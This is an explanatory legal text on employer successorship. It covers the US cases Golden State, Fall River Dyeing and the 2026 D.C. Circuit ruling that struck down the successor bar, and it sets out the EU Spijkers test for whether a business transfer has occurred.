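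Suppose the pump plant is worth $2 million with no claims against it, and the fired machinist is certainly owed $50,000. The table leaves out the cost of rehiring her and assumes that she collects from the buyer whenever the buyer is liable.

| What the buyer knows, and what follows | Price | Buyer's total cost | Seller keeps | Machinist receives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows, and deducts the claim | $1,950,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,950,000 | $50,000 |
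| Knows, and has an indemnity | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,950,000 | $50,000 |
| Could not have known, but has to pay anyway | $2,000,000 | $2,050,000 | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Could not have known, and owes nothing | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,950,000 if the seller pays | $50,000 if the seller pays |

When the buyer knows about the seller's violation, the seller bears the cost under either arrangement. If an unsuspecting buyer had to pay, the seller could keep the full price and leave the buyer $50,000 worse off. The knowledge requirement prevents this, but when the buyer didn't know, the machinist can claim back pay only from the seller, which may have paid out the money and dissolved, and nobody has to give her a job.

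Real claims are less certain. If the machinist has a 60 percent chance of winning, the buyer might deduct $30,000 from the price. It would then lose $20,000 if she wins and gain $30,000 if she doesn't. An indemnity avoids this gamble, but it protects the buyer only as far as the seller can pay. A seller that accepts a lower price also needs the buyer's promise to pay the machinist, since she could otherwise collect from the seller, which would then bear the cost twice.

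A later case involved sums close to the invented figures. Leiferman, a Minneapolis company that installed car windows, had changed its workers' terms before reaching deadlock with their union. According to the Eighth Circuit (2011), a secured creditor forced the company into receivership and sold it, promising to indemnify the buyer for anything the Board might order it to pay. The federal government's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Verrilli, Solomon and colleagues) puts the eventual award at $54,518.25 plus interest and reports that every prospective buyer had insisted on an indemnity. The creditor was still owed about $3 million, and the buyer argued that it was unfair to make the creditor pay the workers too. The appeals court replied that the creditor had freely agreed to the indemnity in order to sell the business.

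Verrilli and colleagues also describe *Peters v. NLRB* (1998), in which the business had changed hands twice and the second buyer had never been able to negotiate such a bargain with the company that broke the law. The Sixth Circuit refused to hold the second buyer liable.

### Why Burns did not protect the buyer

Judge Kilkenny, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit, thought *Burns* required a ruling for All American. It can seem odd to hold a new employer responsible for its predecessor's misconduct if it is not bound by its predecessor's union contract.

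The U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress had a policy against imposing contract terms on an employer that never agreed to them, but none against making a buyer remedy a violation. An employer owes the $31 wage because it agreed to pay it, while the ban on firing people for organizing applies even without the employer's agreement. The order was also a much smaller burden than an inherited contract, since it required one job for Baker and a sum of money, and All American could still dismiss him if he worked badly.

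The order nevertheless gave Baker a right to a job with All American, which his colleagues lacked. If Golden State had rehired him the day before the sale, All American could have declined to take him on, as long as his union activity was not the reason. One justice asked why the buyer should have to hire him "with this albatross around his neck". The best answer is probably that All American kept nearly everyone, so Baker would very likely have kept his job too if Golden State had never fired him. That would have been much harder to assume if All American had hired only half the workforce.

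### Beyond the National Labor Relations Act

Courts have since extended the rule to other federal employment laws, including those on discrimination, pensions and family leave. In *Teed v. Thomas & Betts Power Solutions, L.L.C*, Judge Posner (2013) applied it to unpaid overtime. Workers at Packard had sued under the Fair Labor Standards Act. Packard was profitable, but it had guaranteed a $60 million bank loan to its parent company, which defaulted. Thomas & Betts bought Packard's assets at auction for about $22 million, on the express condition that it would not take on the overtime claims.

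Thomas & Betts had to pay anyway, under a settlement of about $500,000. Posner held that a buyer is liable in federal labor and employment cases unless there is a good reason to excuse it. A buyer can be excused if it did not know about the claim, but not because the sale contract disclaimed liability. He acknowledged that judges had added this remedy to statutes that did not mention it, but Thomas & Betts had not asked the court to abandon the rule.

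The case also shows that buyers don't always adjust the price. Thomas & Betts knew about the lawsuit but said it had not lowered its bid, which suggested to Posner that it had not expected to be liable. If it had bid less, the bank would have received less from the sale, and the workers would in effect have been paid ahead of the bank, a secured lender. Posner thought this would be a good reason to deny liability after an insolvent company defaults, but nobody had raised it.

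### Is it fair to an innocent buyer?

Morton Jackson, who argued for the companies in *Golden State*, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the order imposed sanctions on a party that was "totally innocent". All American had done nothing to Baker, but the order was meant to compensate him rather than punish All American. The Board did not order All American to stop committing unfair labor practices, as it would order a wrongdoer to do. The Seventh Circuit later made the same distinction in *Musikiwamba*, holding that courts should not impose punitive damages on a successor.

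A buyer that knows about a claim and buys anyway has little reason to complain. Jackson's objection is more persuasive where the Board has only inferred the knowledge because, as he pointed out, a buyer that did not actually know had no chance to negotiate over the claim. All American had some protection. Golden State had promised in the contract that there was no undisclosed litigation, and Crofoot agreed at the Board's hearing to cover All American's back-pay liability. Golden State was also still in business and had other assets. A buyer without these protections might have had to bear the loss itself, on equally weak evidence.

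Jackson also predicted that buyers would avoid becoming successors by hiring none of the old workers. The tactic is unlawful, as Verrilli and colleagues point out, and it would often fail because liability for past violations depends on whether the buyer knew of them and continued the business, not on whether the old workers form a majority.

His point about other workers is harder to answer. If the business has no vacancy, someone who had no part in the firing may have to leave so that the victim can return. A lower purchase price or an indemnity protects the buyer but not that worker. A preferential hiring list would protect the worker's job but keep the victim waiting.

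## Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB (1987): which business counts as the same, and when

Burns took over the Lockheed guards' jobs overnight, and All American kept the Sacramento bottling plant running without a break, so neither case showed how much a business can change before its new owner stops being a successor. The Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987) came much closer to that limit. The old company had laid off its workers seven months before the new one started hiring, and the new one had dropped the work that once made up most of the old company's business. Six of the nine justices still held that the new company had to bargain with the old union.

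### A dye plant closes and reopens

Sterlingwale dyed and finished cloth in Fall River, Massachusetts, for more than thirty years. In 1981, 60 to 70 percent of its business was "converting", which meant buying unfinished fabric, dyeing it and selling it to clothing makers. The rest was "commission" dyeing, in which customers sent in their own fabric. Converting required capital to buy the fabric and a sales force to sell it, but the dyeing was the same for both.

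A local of the United Textile Workers had represented the production and maintenance workers for almost as long as Sterlingwale had existed. By 1982, according to the National Labor Relations Board's brief to the Supreme Court, the production workforce had fallen from more than 200 to about 150 in three years, and the union had agreed to extend its contract for a year without a raise. In February, the company ran out of money for converting and laid off all its production workers. A small crew stayed to ship the remaining orders and maintain the machinery while the president, Leonard Ansin, looked for a partner to revive the business. He found none, and in late summer the company closed and signed over its assets for the benefit of its creditors, one of the main ones being his mother, who held the mortgage on most of the property.

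Herbert Chace and Arthur Friedman then formed Fall River Dyeing & Finishing. Chace had worked at Sterlingwale for 27 years, become a vice president and taken part in bargaining with the union. Friedman ran Marcamy, one of Sterlingwale's major customers. Through Marcamy, they bought the plant and equipment from the creditors, and they also bought some of the inventory at auction. They intended to do only commission dyeing. In September, they began advertising for workers in a local newspaper. On October 19, the union asked the company to recognize it and start bargaining, and the company replied that the request had "no legal basis".

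### Continuity from the workers' point of view

To decide whether a new employer is a successor, the Board considers all the circumstances and asks whether there is substantial continuity between the old business and the new one. The Supreme Court listed the main factors the Board compares. The table applies them to the dye plant, using facts from the majority opinion and Justice Powell's dissent.

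| Factor | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business | Dyeing and finishing cloth | No more converting |
| Jobs and working conditions | The same job classifications | Fewer workers and shifts, and longer shifts |
| Supervisors | 8 of the 12 had supervised at Sterlingwale, and 3 others had worked in production there | 1 of the 12 was an outsider |
| Production process | The same process on the same machines | Two of the three old buildings were no longer in use |
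| Products | No new product line | The company no longer sold its own cloth |
| Customers | Over half the volume came from former Sterlingwale customers, especially Marcamy | No customer list came with the assets |

The Board asks whether the workers who were kept on would "understandably view their job situations as essentially unaltered". The Court therefore gave little weight to the perspective of a banker or a sales manager, who might well have said that this was a different company. A dyer runs the same machine in the same way whether the cloth belongs to her employer or to a customer, so the Court thought that the end of converting had not changed the essential nature of the jobs.

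The Court justified this focus by pointing to the Act's aim of industrial peace. If workers return to essentially the same jobs but without the union they expected to represent them, their anger may cause the unrest that Congress wanted to prevent. The focus also suits the obligation at stake, because the new employer and the union will bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, which have little to do with how the company finances its cloth.

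For the same reason, it mattered little that Fall River Dyeing had never dealt directly with Sterlingwale, had bought inventory on the open market, and had not taken on Sterlingwale's trade name or debts. The Court said that how a successor gets its predecessor's assets is generally not decisive if other facts show continuity.

In applying the test, the Board considers only the workers who got jobs with the new company. Sterlingwale had laid off more than 150 people in February 1982, and by mid-January 1983 only about 36 of them were back at the plant; for the others, the business had ended. The test also involves some guesswork, because the Board doesn't poll the workforce. It uses facts about things such as machines and supervisors to infer how a sensible worker would see the change.

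### The seven-month gap

The gap was probably the company's best argument. The Supreme Court treated it as one factor among many, relevant only if other facts also pointed to a break. The Court added that the gap was less clear-cut than it looked, because the small crew had kept shipping goods after the layoff and Ansin had tried to save the business until late summer, as the union knew. The new company had also aimed its newspaper advertisements at Sterlingwale's old workforce.

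Justice Powell, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice O'Connor, thought the evidence of a break was "overwhelming". He counted nine months without production, because the new plant did not begin operating until November. The union's contract had expired in April, and the old company had stopped paying health insurance premiums. He saw no reason for a laid-off worker to expect a corporation that did not yet exist to restart the plant, and he thought a newspaper advertisement would hardly have suggested that she was getting her old job back. The new company had not acquired the personnel files, so she presumably lost the benefit of a good work record.

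Powell also had a precedent in *Radiant Fashions* (1973), where the Board found no successorship after a gap of two and a half to three months, even though the new company used the same location, equipment and supervisors. That company had also bought only assets, served a different market and received no customers through the sale.

The two sides were partly describing different moments. Powell's evidence is about what a laid-off worker could expect in the summer of 1982, while the majority's is about what a rehired worker found that autumn. If the purpose is to avoid unrest at the plant, the majority's evidence seems more relevant, because a worker who is back at her old machine under her old supervisor may resent losing her union even if she never expected to return. But the majority also relied on workers' "legitimate expectations" of continued representation, and it is hard to see how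 those expectations survived such a complete shutdown.

The decision also gives little guidance on how long a gap is too long. A comment in the *Ohio State Law Journal*, *Fall River* (1989), argues that the Court merely accepted the Board's judgment on these facts, and that the case should not be read to mean that a gap of seven months or less never matters. It reports that the Board had already moved in that direction in *Briggs Plumbingware*, where it discounted a three-month gap because the gap in the *Fall River* case was longer.

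### When to count the workers

A successor must bargain only if most of its workers came from its predecessor. In *Burns*, the Court could count the guards on July 1, because the company started that day with its workforce in place. Fall River Dyeing grew from 21 workers to 107 in about six months, and the share of former Sterlingwale workers fell.

| Date | All workers | From Sterlingwale | Share |
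|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 19, 1982 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Mid-January 1983 | 55 | 36 | 65% |
| End of March 1983 | about 100 | 51 | about 51% |
| Mid-April 1983 | 107 | 52 or 53 | just under 50% |

The date of the count decided the case, because the company had to bargain if the Board counted in January but not if it counted in mid-April. According to the Board's brief, former Sterlingwale workers stopped being a majority in late March or early April, when the workforce reached 105. Even in mid-April, the union would have had its majority if one or two of the last outsiders hired had been former Sterlingwale workers instead.

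The Board chose January under its "substantial and representative complement" rule. Under this rule, the Board counts workers once the new workforce is large enough, and fills enough of the planned jobs, to represent the eventual workforce. The Board had developed the rule for union elections at growing workplaces, where voting too early lets a handful of people choose for everyone hired later, but waiting for the last hire may leave the first workers without a union for months or years.

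To find the right date, the Board asks whether the employer has substantially filled its job classifications and reached roughly normal production. It also considers the size of the workforce on the proposed date, how soon a much larger workforce is expected, and how certain that expansion is.

Fall River Dyeing wanted the Board to wait until the company had finished hiring before counting its workers. It cited a statement in *Burns* that the duty to bargain may not be clear until a successor has hired its "full complement" of employees. The Supreme Court said this statement came from a discussion of who sets the initial terms, and did not fix the date for counting workers. Waiting would also leave workers who already had a union unrepresented for the whole start-up period. And a new business may find it hard to say when it has finished hiring, because its owners' plans can keep growing.

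The rule puts the new employer in an awkward position, because it has to judge for itself when its duty to bargain begins. If it refuses to bargain after that date, it violates the duty. If it recognizes the union too early, it may be unlawfully supporting a union that has no majority. The Court thought employers could manage this, since they know their own hiring plans and a good-faith mistake leads only to an order to correct it.

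### Was January the right date?

The majority had some good evidence for choosing January. By then, the company had met its first hiring goal, begun normal production, filled virtually all the job classifications and hired just over half of the workers it would eventually employ. The majority thought the second shift was still uncertain, because Chace had testified that the company would hire 55 to 60 people and then "see how business would be".

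Powell quoted the rest of Chace's answer, in which he said the company planned two full shifts by the end of March or April. It kept to that schedule, and the second shift had already begun on a small scale by mid-January. There was also evidence that textile finishing needs two shifts to work properly. Powell accepted that an early count can be useful when hiring is sporadic or growth is speculative, but here the Board could have waited three months and counted everyone. The company had finished hiring by the time of the Board's hearing in May, so the judge relied on a January estimate that he could see had turned out wrong.

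The *Fall River* comment makes a similar argument, and claims that four of the Board's five criteria pointed away from January. That may be a little strong. The second criterion is debatable, because the comment assumes that normal production meant two shifts, whereas the majority was satisfied with one shift running normally. But the expansion was already under way and would nearly double the workforce within three months, so it is hard to call it distant or doubtful. On the Board's own criteria, Powell seems to have the better argument about the date.

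He objected more broadly that the company had to recognize a union that most of its workers had never chosen. The National Labor Relations Board answered this well in its brief. Workers hired after a union election also have no vote in it. If Sterlingwale had survived and hired fifty outsiders, its union would have kept representing everyone until somebody showed that the union had lost its majority. The Board argued that the same expansion under a new owner should have the same effect.

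An early count can also hurt a union. As Powell pointed out, if unusually few of the first workers come from the old company, the full workforce may lose representation that most of its members want. At the pump plant, this could happen if the buyer staffed its first shift mainly with outsiders and then brought back most of the old machinists for the second.

In a footnote to the majority opinion, the Court said the case did not require it to decide whether a successor must hire a majority of its predecessor's workers or draw a majority of its own workforce from them. Some of the Court's earlier language could mean the first. Under that test, Fall River Dyeing would have won whatever the date of the count, because it hired only about a third of the 150 or so people Sterlingwale had laid off. The Board and the appeals courts use the second test, which fits the purpose of the count better,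 since the union would be representing the new employer's workers.

### A request that stays open

The new employer's duty to bargain begins only once the union has asked it to. The union asked in October, three months before the January count, and never repeated the request. One Board member would have dismissed the case for this reason.

The Supreme Court approved the Board's "continuing demand" rule, under which a union's early request to bargain stays in force until the employer reaches a representative complement. Without the rule, a union would have to keep repeating its request in the hope of making it at the right time. The union usually knows little about the new owner's plans, and in this case it learned of the takeover only afterward. The employer can tell from its own records how many workers it has hired and whether the union has already made a request. The Court saw less reason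 for the rule in an ordinary organizing campaign, where the union is the one that knows how many workers support it.

The rule put very little burden on Fall River Dyeing. The union had filed a charge with the Board on November 1, and the company had consistently denied that it would ever have to bargain, so it would probably have given the same reply to a second letter in January.

### From a majority of old workers to a majority for the union

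Even in January, nobody had shown that the 36 former Sterlingwale workers wanted the union, and some of them may never have voted on it. The Board instead presumes that a certified union has majority support. This presumption is nearly conclusive for the first year after certification. After that, an employer can rebut it with evidence.

The union in *Burns* was still in its first year after certification, but the union in *Fall River* had represented the plant for decades. Five justices held that the weaker, rebuttable presumption also survives a change of employer. Justice White, who wrote *Burns*, voted against the company but did not join this part of the opinion. Powell did not decide the point, though he thought it reasonable for the presumption to weaken as the certification ages.

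The Chamber of Commerce, supporting the company, argued that the presumption needed some factual basis in the new workforce. The Supreme Court replied that the presumptions rest on policy more than on certainty about what workers want. They let a union concentrate on getting a good agreement instead of constantly proving its support, and they remove an employer's incentive to delay bargaining until that support fades. The Court thought both reasons were especially strong in a takeover. The union has no relationship with the new employer, and newly hired workers may avoid the union for fear of losing their jobs. They may also blame the union for what happened under the old owner, as some former Sterlingwale workers apparently did because it had failed to get them their severance, vacation pay and health insurance payments.

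A successor could still challenge the union despite the presumption. In 1987, it could ask the Board for an election, which Fall River Dyeing never did. It could also stop bargaining if it showed that the union had lost its majority, or that there were good objective reasons to doubt the majority. The standard for ending recognition has since become stricter. In its 2026 ruling on Hospital Menonita, the D.C. Circuit described a rule under which the employer must prove that the union has in fact lost its majority.

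Three days before the Board's hearing, some of the dye plant's workers signed petitions against the union. The Court agreed that the Board could disregard the petitions because the company had by then been unlawfully refusing to bargain for months, and a loss of support was a foreseeable result. One worker testified that people had signed because they were afraid the case would delay an expected raise. The *Fall River* comment argues that the Board was wrong to ignore this evidence. The Court's reasoning is fairly convincing on these facts, but it depends on the refusal having been unlawful in January, and therefore on the disputed date.

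### The successor bar

Under *Fall River*, an inherited union could lose its position within weeks if most of the workers turned against it. The Board has repeatedly reversed itself on the successor bar, a rule that protects such a union from challenges for a set period. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2024 opinion on Hospital Menonita, the Board allowed challenges in 1975, barred them in 1981 and allowed them again in 1985, after a federal appeals court had found no basis for the bar.

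In *St. Elizabeth Manor* (1999), the Board brought the protection back and first called it the successor bar. It held that once a successor has to recognize a union, the union should have a "reasonable period" to bargain without a challenge to its majority from the employer, the workers or a rival union. The Board reasoned that a union and a new employer have to negotiate everything from the beginning. The new employer may already have cut pay, and workers worried about their jobs may turn against the union before it can show what it can do. The employer may also be reluctant to commit to talks with a union that could be gone in a month.

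The Board abandoned the successor bar in *MV Transportation* (2002), partly because of how it combined with the "contract bar", which blocks challenges to a union during the first three years of a collective agreement. Workers could face a contract bar under the old employer, a successor bar after the takeover, and another contract bar once the new employer signed an agreement. The Board calculated that they might be unable to replace their union for up to six years.

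In *UGL-UNICCO* (2011), the Board restored the bar but limited it to between six months and a year. It also shortened the contract bar to two years in some cases where workers had no recent chance to challenge the union. It thought its 2002 decision had overlooked that bargaining with a successor is an entirely new relationship, even if the union and the workers have known each other for decades. It also thought that changes in support for the union should not interrupt bargaining, as long as workers could periodically reconsider.

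The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England and Puerto Rico, upheld this version in *Lily Transportation* (2017). Retired Supreme Court Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that neither *Burns* nor *Fall River* prevented it, because their references to a rebuttable presumption described the law at the time and did not require the Board to keep it.

### Five bargaining units at a hospital

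Hospital Menonita bought another hospital in Guayama, Puerto Rico, in September 2017 and hired its entire staff on new terms. The union there represented five bargaining units: registered nurses, practical nurses, medical technologists, technicians and clerical workers. Its agreements for three of the units had expired years earlier, and it had never reached an agreement for the other two.

The hospital recognized the union on November 6. Within six months, it withdrew recognition unit by unit, starting with the technicians on February 5, 2018 and ending with the practical nurses on April 24. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2024 opinion, the two sides never held a face-to-face bargaining session. The day after withdrawing recognition for the technicians, the hospital told them they would get a raise and fully paid health insurance as non-union employees.

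The hospital said it had evidence that most workers in every unit, and all workers in one, had rejected the union. The Board's administrative law judge refused to hear this evidence because it made no difference under the successor bar, so nobody has tested it. It is unclear whether the technicians' raise influenced the other units, or where the evidence came from. Blank Rome's *D.C. Circuit Rejects NLRB “Successor Bar” for Unionized Business Acquisitions* points out that an employer may not solicit such evidence.

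The 2024 panel upheld the Board. Judge Katsas agreed because the *Chevron* doctrine then generally required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But he noted a plausible argument that the Act prohibited the bar altogether. Four months later, *Loper Bright* ended that deference, and the hospital got a second hearing.

### The ruling of July 2026

Judge Rao wrote the D.C. Circuit's new opinion, which Judge Walker joined. She relied mainly on workers' right under section 7 to bargain through representatives "of their own choosing" or not at all, and on the majority requirement in section 9(a). In her view, the bar suspended both for up to a year, because it required the hospital to bargain with the union even if everyone knew most workers did not want it. Without the bar, an employer that knowingly recognized a minority union would break the law.

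She also relied on section 9(c)(3), which bans a second election within twelve months and is the Act's only express time limit on challenges. She reasoned that when Congress makes one exception to a rule, an agency usually can't add others. The Supreme Court had allowed the Board to protect newly certified unions for a year, but that protection was tied to an election and to the period in which the Act barred another, and a takeover involves no election. She rejected the Board's appeal to industrial peace because she thought Congress had already decided how to balance stability against workers' freedom to choose.

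Judge Randolph, dissenting, read *Loper Bright* as ending only the assumption that an unclear statute gives an agency the power to interpret it. In his view, it did not affect the policymaking power that Congress had given the Board directly. *Fall River* had deferred to the Board's successorship rules without citing *Chevron*, although *Chevron* had been decided three years earlier. He also quoted a 1998 opinion in which Justice Scalia wrote that the Board can "of course" adopt presumptions contrary to fact to further a policy. Scalia's example was the irrebuttable presumption in the year after certification.

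Rao answered that *Fall River* and the later cases approved Board rules only if they were "consistent with the Act", and that after *Loper Bright* a court has to decide for itself whether they are. That seems right but incomplete. Scalia's example doesn't help Randolph much either, because the certification year follows an election and so fits the exception Congress wrote.

It is less clear that the Act forbids the bar. Section 9(c)(3) restricts when the Board may hold elections and does not mention what an employer may do after a takeover. Rao's argument about a single exception could also count against the contract bar, which the Board also created and can last three times as long. She distinguished a 1996 Supreme Court decision on that bar by pointing out that it involved a presumption that employers could overcome in several ways and workers could challenge through an election petition.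 But she did not explain whether her reading of the Act would allow the full contract bar.

### What survives the ruling

The successor still has a duty to bargain, and the union is still presumed to have a majority unless the presumption is rebutted. The ruling removes only the absolute ban on challenging that majority during the protected period, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Strikes Down NLRB “Successor Bar” Rule*.

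Suppose the pump plant's buyer hires a hundred people, 70 of them from the old workforce, and recognizes the union. Two months later, 60 of the hundred sign a petition against the union without encouragement from management. Under the successor bar, the buyer must ignore the petition and keep bargaining for at least four more months. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the buyer can stop bargaining and, if the union files a charge, defend itself by proving that the union had lost its majority. If it can't prove this, it has committed an unfair labor practice.

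The D.C. Circuit held that Hospital Menonita was entitled to present its evidence and returned the case to the Board. The court did not find that the union had lost its majority in any of the five units, so the hospital has not finally won either.

The ruling probably does not endanger the rest of *Fall River*. Mondaq's *The D.C. Circuit Strikes Down The NLRB's Successor Bar* suggests that the ruling mainly threatens Board rules on subjects that the Act expressly addresses. The Act doesn't mention continuity between businesses or when to count a successor's workers. The Supreme Court has also approved the Board's rules on both, and lower courts have to follow its decisions.

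Other appeals courts may disagree about the bar, as Tim Garrett and Hunter Yoches warn in Legal 500. *Lily Transportation* still stands in the First Circuit, though it relied on *Chevron*. That circuit includes Puerto Rico, where the hospital is, but the hospital avoided the precedent by taking its case to the D.C. Circuit, as other employers can.

As of December 2026, there appears to have been no rehearing, Supreme Court review or Board decision overruling the bar. The Board's 2011 rule therefore remains in force, but it probably won't last long. Two current members, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, disagreed with the bar in a footnote to another case in March 2026. James Macy, a Republican the Senate confirmed in August, could give them the third vote they need to overrule it.

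The Board's new majority found another way to discard a precedent in its first reversal, *Lion Elastomers*, decided on September 23. According to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026), the Board said it was only recognizing the legal effect of a Fifth Circuit ruling. David Prouty, the one Democrat, objected that this undermined the Board's practice of not treating a single appeals court's decision as binding nationwide. The same approach would be harder to use against the successor bar. The Fifth Circuit had thrown out the decision in which the Board adopted the rule at issue in *Lion Elastomers*, whereas the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce an order that applied *UGL-UNICCO* and left that 2011 decision in place. To end the bar nationwide, the Board would probably have to overrule *UGL-UNICCO* openly.

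## Spijkers v. Benedik (1986): whether a business keeps its identity

Jozef Spijkers wanted a new owner to employ him, whereas the union in *Fall River* wanted to bargain for workers the new owner had already hired. He was assistant manager of a slaughterhouse in the Dutch town of Ubach over Worms, and the company that bought it kept everyone except him and one colleague. American law would have given him little help unless the buyer had turned him down for an unlawful reason, such as union activity. Under the Acquired Rights Directive, his contract would pass to the buyer automatically if there had been a transfer. His case led to the Court of Justice's first ruling on what a transfer is, according to *Recent Developments in the Law Relating to Transfers of Undertakings* (Garde, 2002).

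### From Colaris to Benedik

The European Court of Justice's *Spijkers / Benedik* (1986) gives the facts as the Dutch courts found them. A company called Colaris had run a slaughterhouse. By December 1982, the slaughterhouse had stopped work completely and had no goodwill left, meaning that its reputation and customer relationships had lost their value. That month, Benedik CV bought the whole slaughterhouse, including the offices, the land and some movable goods. It reopened the slaughterhouse on February 7, 1983 and ran it jointly with a second Benedik company.

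The French text of the judgment dates the sale December 17, but December 27 is probably right. Sir Gordon Slynn used the later date in the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* (1986), the independent advice the judges receive before they rule, and Spijkers claimed his wages from that day. If the sale was on December 27, the slaughterhouse reopened six weeks later, in addition to the time it had already stood idle before the sale.

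Slynn added that the other worker Benedik left out was ill and unfit for work. Beltzer and Zondag (2001), in *De positie van werknemers bij overgang van onderneming, fusies en splitsingen*, explain that the Dutch transfer rules require a buyer to take on the entire staff so that it cannot leave the sick and the weak behind. Nothing in the judgment explains why Benedik left out Spijkers.

Colaris went bankrupt on March 3, 1983. Six days later, Spijkers asked a judge in Maastricht to order the Benedik companies to pay his wages and give him work within two days of the ruling. The bankruptcy came after the sale, which helped him because the Court of Justice later held in *Abels* (1985) that the directive did not apply to a business sold in its owner's bankruptcy.

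### What the Hoge Raad asked

The Maastricht judge rejected the claim. As Heerma van Voss (2005), in *De verhouding tussen de Hoge Raad en de Europese rechters*, describes it, the judge thought there could be no transfer because the business had come to a standstill. An appeal court agreed. Spijkers then went to the Hoge Raad, the highest Dutch court, which paused the case and put three questions to the Court of Justice:

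1. Is there a transfer when a buyer acquires buildings and goods that allow it to continue the seller's activities, and then does similar work there?
2. Does it rule out a transfer that the seller had stopped work entirely and its goodwill had no value?
3. Does it rule out a transfer that the customers did not pass to the buyer?

The question about goodwill had some basis in Dutch legislative history. In 1979–80, an explanatory note before the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, described the directive as covering the transfer of a whole business, with its buildings, machines, other equipment and goodwill.

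Spijkers argued that a transfer takes place whenever the means of production and the activities pass as a unit from one business owner to another. On this view, the standstill and the lost goodwill were irrelevant. Benedik made no submissions in Luxembourg, but the Dutch and British governments and the European Commission all argued that courts should consider every circumstance of the deal and treat none as decisive.

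They disagreed about what this inquiry should establish. Britain and the Commission would have asked whether the buyer had received an existing business that it could continue. The Dutch government thought the buyer had to actually continue the seller's activities in the same business. The difference would matter if someone bought a working slaughterhouse and closed it the next day.

### Disposed of as a going concern

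The European Court of Justice preferred the Dutch government's view. It reasoned that the directive was meant to keep employment relationships going within an economic entity when the owner changed, so the decisive question was whether the entity had kept its identity.

Selling a business's assets is therefore not enough for a transfer. The national court has to decide whether the business "was disposed of as a going concern", in the English wording reproduced in *Spijkers v Gebroeders Benedik Abattoir*. The main sign of this is that the new employer continues or resumes the operation, with the same or similar activities. The Court stopped short of making this a requirement, so it is hard to say whether a transfer has occurred when a buyer closes a working slaughterhouse the day after the sale.

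The phrase "going concern" fits poorly here because the slaughterhouse had stopped operating. The Dutch wording, *lopend bedrijf*, literally means "running business" and has the same problem. The French text, "une entité économique encore existante" (an economic entity that still exists), is closer to what the Court seems to have meant. The Court included businesses that the buyer "resumed", which made clear that a business can stop for a while and still be a going concern. The Maastricht judge had therefore been wrong to treat the standstill as decisive.

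### The seven factors

The Court named seven facts that a national court should consider, among any others that characterise the deal.

The type of business affects how much the other facts matter. A pump plant can't run without its machines, while a cleaning firm needs little besides its cleaners. The Court developed this distinction in later cases.

Tangible assets include buildings, machines and vehicles. If the pump plant's buyer takes over the building with the lathes still in place, that suggests a transfer, whereas buying six of the lathes and shipping them to another town is probably just a purchase of equipment.

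The value of the intangible assets at the time of the transfer also counts. Besides goodwill, these can include licences, patents, copyright and specialised software, which Eurofound's *Employment protection in relation to business transfers* (2016) lists among the usual signs of a transfer in Austria. A pump maker's patent, for example, would count for much less if it had only a month left to run.

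The court must also consider how many of the staff the new employer took over, but translations of this factor differ. Thüsing and Horler translate it as whether the buyer took on the majority of the employees, while Heerma van Voss, writing in Dutch, has "vrijwel al het personeel" (nearly all the staff). A buyer that hired 60 of the pump plant's hundred workers would meet only the first description. Benedik met both because it had hired all but two of the employees.

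Thüsing and Horler give customer files, dealerships and exclusive supply agreements as examples of how customers can pass to the buyer. Slynn did not think a transfer always required customers to pass, since a buyer might want to use the business to supply its own existing customers, or to sell wholesale instead of retail. He also accepted that the sale of goodwill, contracts or customer lists could sometimes be a transfer even if no physical assets changed hands.

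The sixth factor is how similar the activities are before and after the sale. A slaughterhouse that installs a new cutting line is still doing much the same thing, but one that becomes a furniture warehouse isn't. Thüsing and Horler doubt that similarity is much use as evidence of a transfer. Carrying on the same activity is not enough by itself, and where the assets, staff or customers have passed, the activity will usually be similar anyway. A change of activity can still be good evidence against a transfer.

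Finally, the court considers how long the business was closed. Slynn noted that a new owner may want time to renovate, and thought a court could find a transfer if the owner kept the employees on for that purpose and then reopened. There is no fixed limit. According to Thüsing and Horler, the permissible length depends on the activity, and especially on whether the business keeps its ties with its customers. A seaside hotel can close from October to April without losing its customers, but a daily newspaper that closed for that long would probably lose most of its readers.

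The Court added that these factors are only parts of an overall assessment, and that a judge must not consider any of them in isolation. It left that assessment to the national court.

### The factors at the slaughterhouse

The Court of Justice never applied its list to Benedik, so the last column of the table is only one reading of the facts.

| Factor | What happened | Does it suggest a transfer? |
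|---|---|---|
| Type of business | A slaughterhouse, which needs premises and equipment | Makes the tangible assets important |
| Tangible assets | Benedik bought the whole slaughterhouse, the offices, the land and some goods | Yes |
| Value of intangible assets | None left at the time of the sale | No |
| Staff taken over | Everyone except Spijkers and his sick colleague | Yes, strongly |
| Customers | Not taken over, though the parties disputed this | No |
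| Similarity of activities | The same kind of work, though the parties disputed this too | Yes |
| Length of suspension | Already closed when sold, and reopened about six weeks later | Somewhat against |

The three facts against a transfer largely result from Colaris's failure, since a slaughterhouse that stops slaughtering soon loses its customers and goodwill. Counting the three facts separately would therefore exaggerate their importance. In favor of a transfer, nearly all the same people went back to the same building to do the same kind of work. A transfer seems the better answer, provided that Benedik did carry on a similar activity.

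According to Heerma van Voss, the Hoge Raad held on February 13, 1987 that the standstill alone could not rule out a transfer. Weighing all the factors was a question of fact, which the Hoge Raad could not settle itself, so it sent the case to a court of appeal. Heerma van Voss does not report what that court decided.

### Whose identity?

Colaris remained a separate company after the sale and went bankrupt about nine weeks later. Only the slaughterhouse could pass to Benedik, as a working organisation made up of people, premises and equipment. Thüsing and Horler accordingly define the employer as whoever is responsible for running the business and has an employer's obligations to its workers, regardless of who owns it. As Beltzer and Zondag note, a business can therefore pass to a new employer under a lease while the building keeps the same owner.

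The Court's idea of identity also depends on the directive's purpose. The Court was deciding whether enough of the old organisation remained for the workers' jobs to continue in it. Someone with a different purpose, such as a customer deciding whether to trust the meat, might reasonably consider the business new after the same sale.

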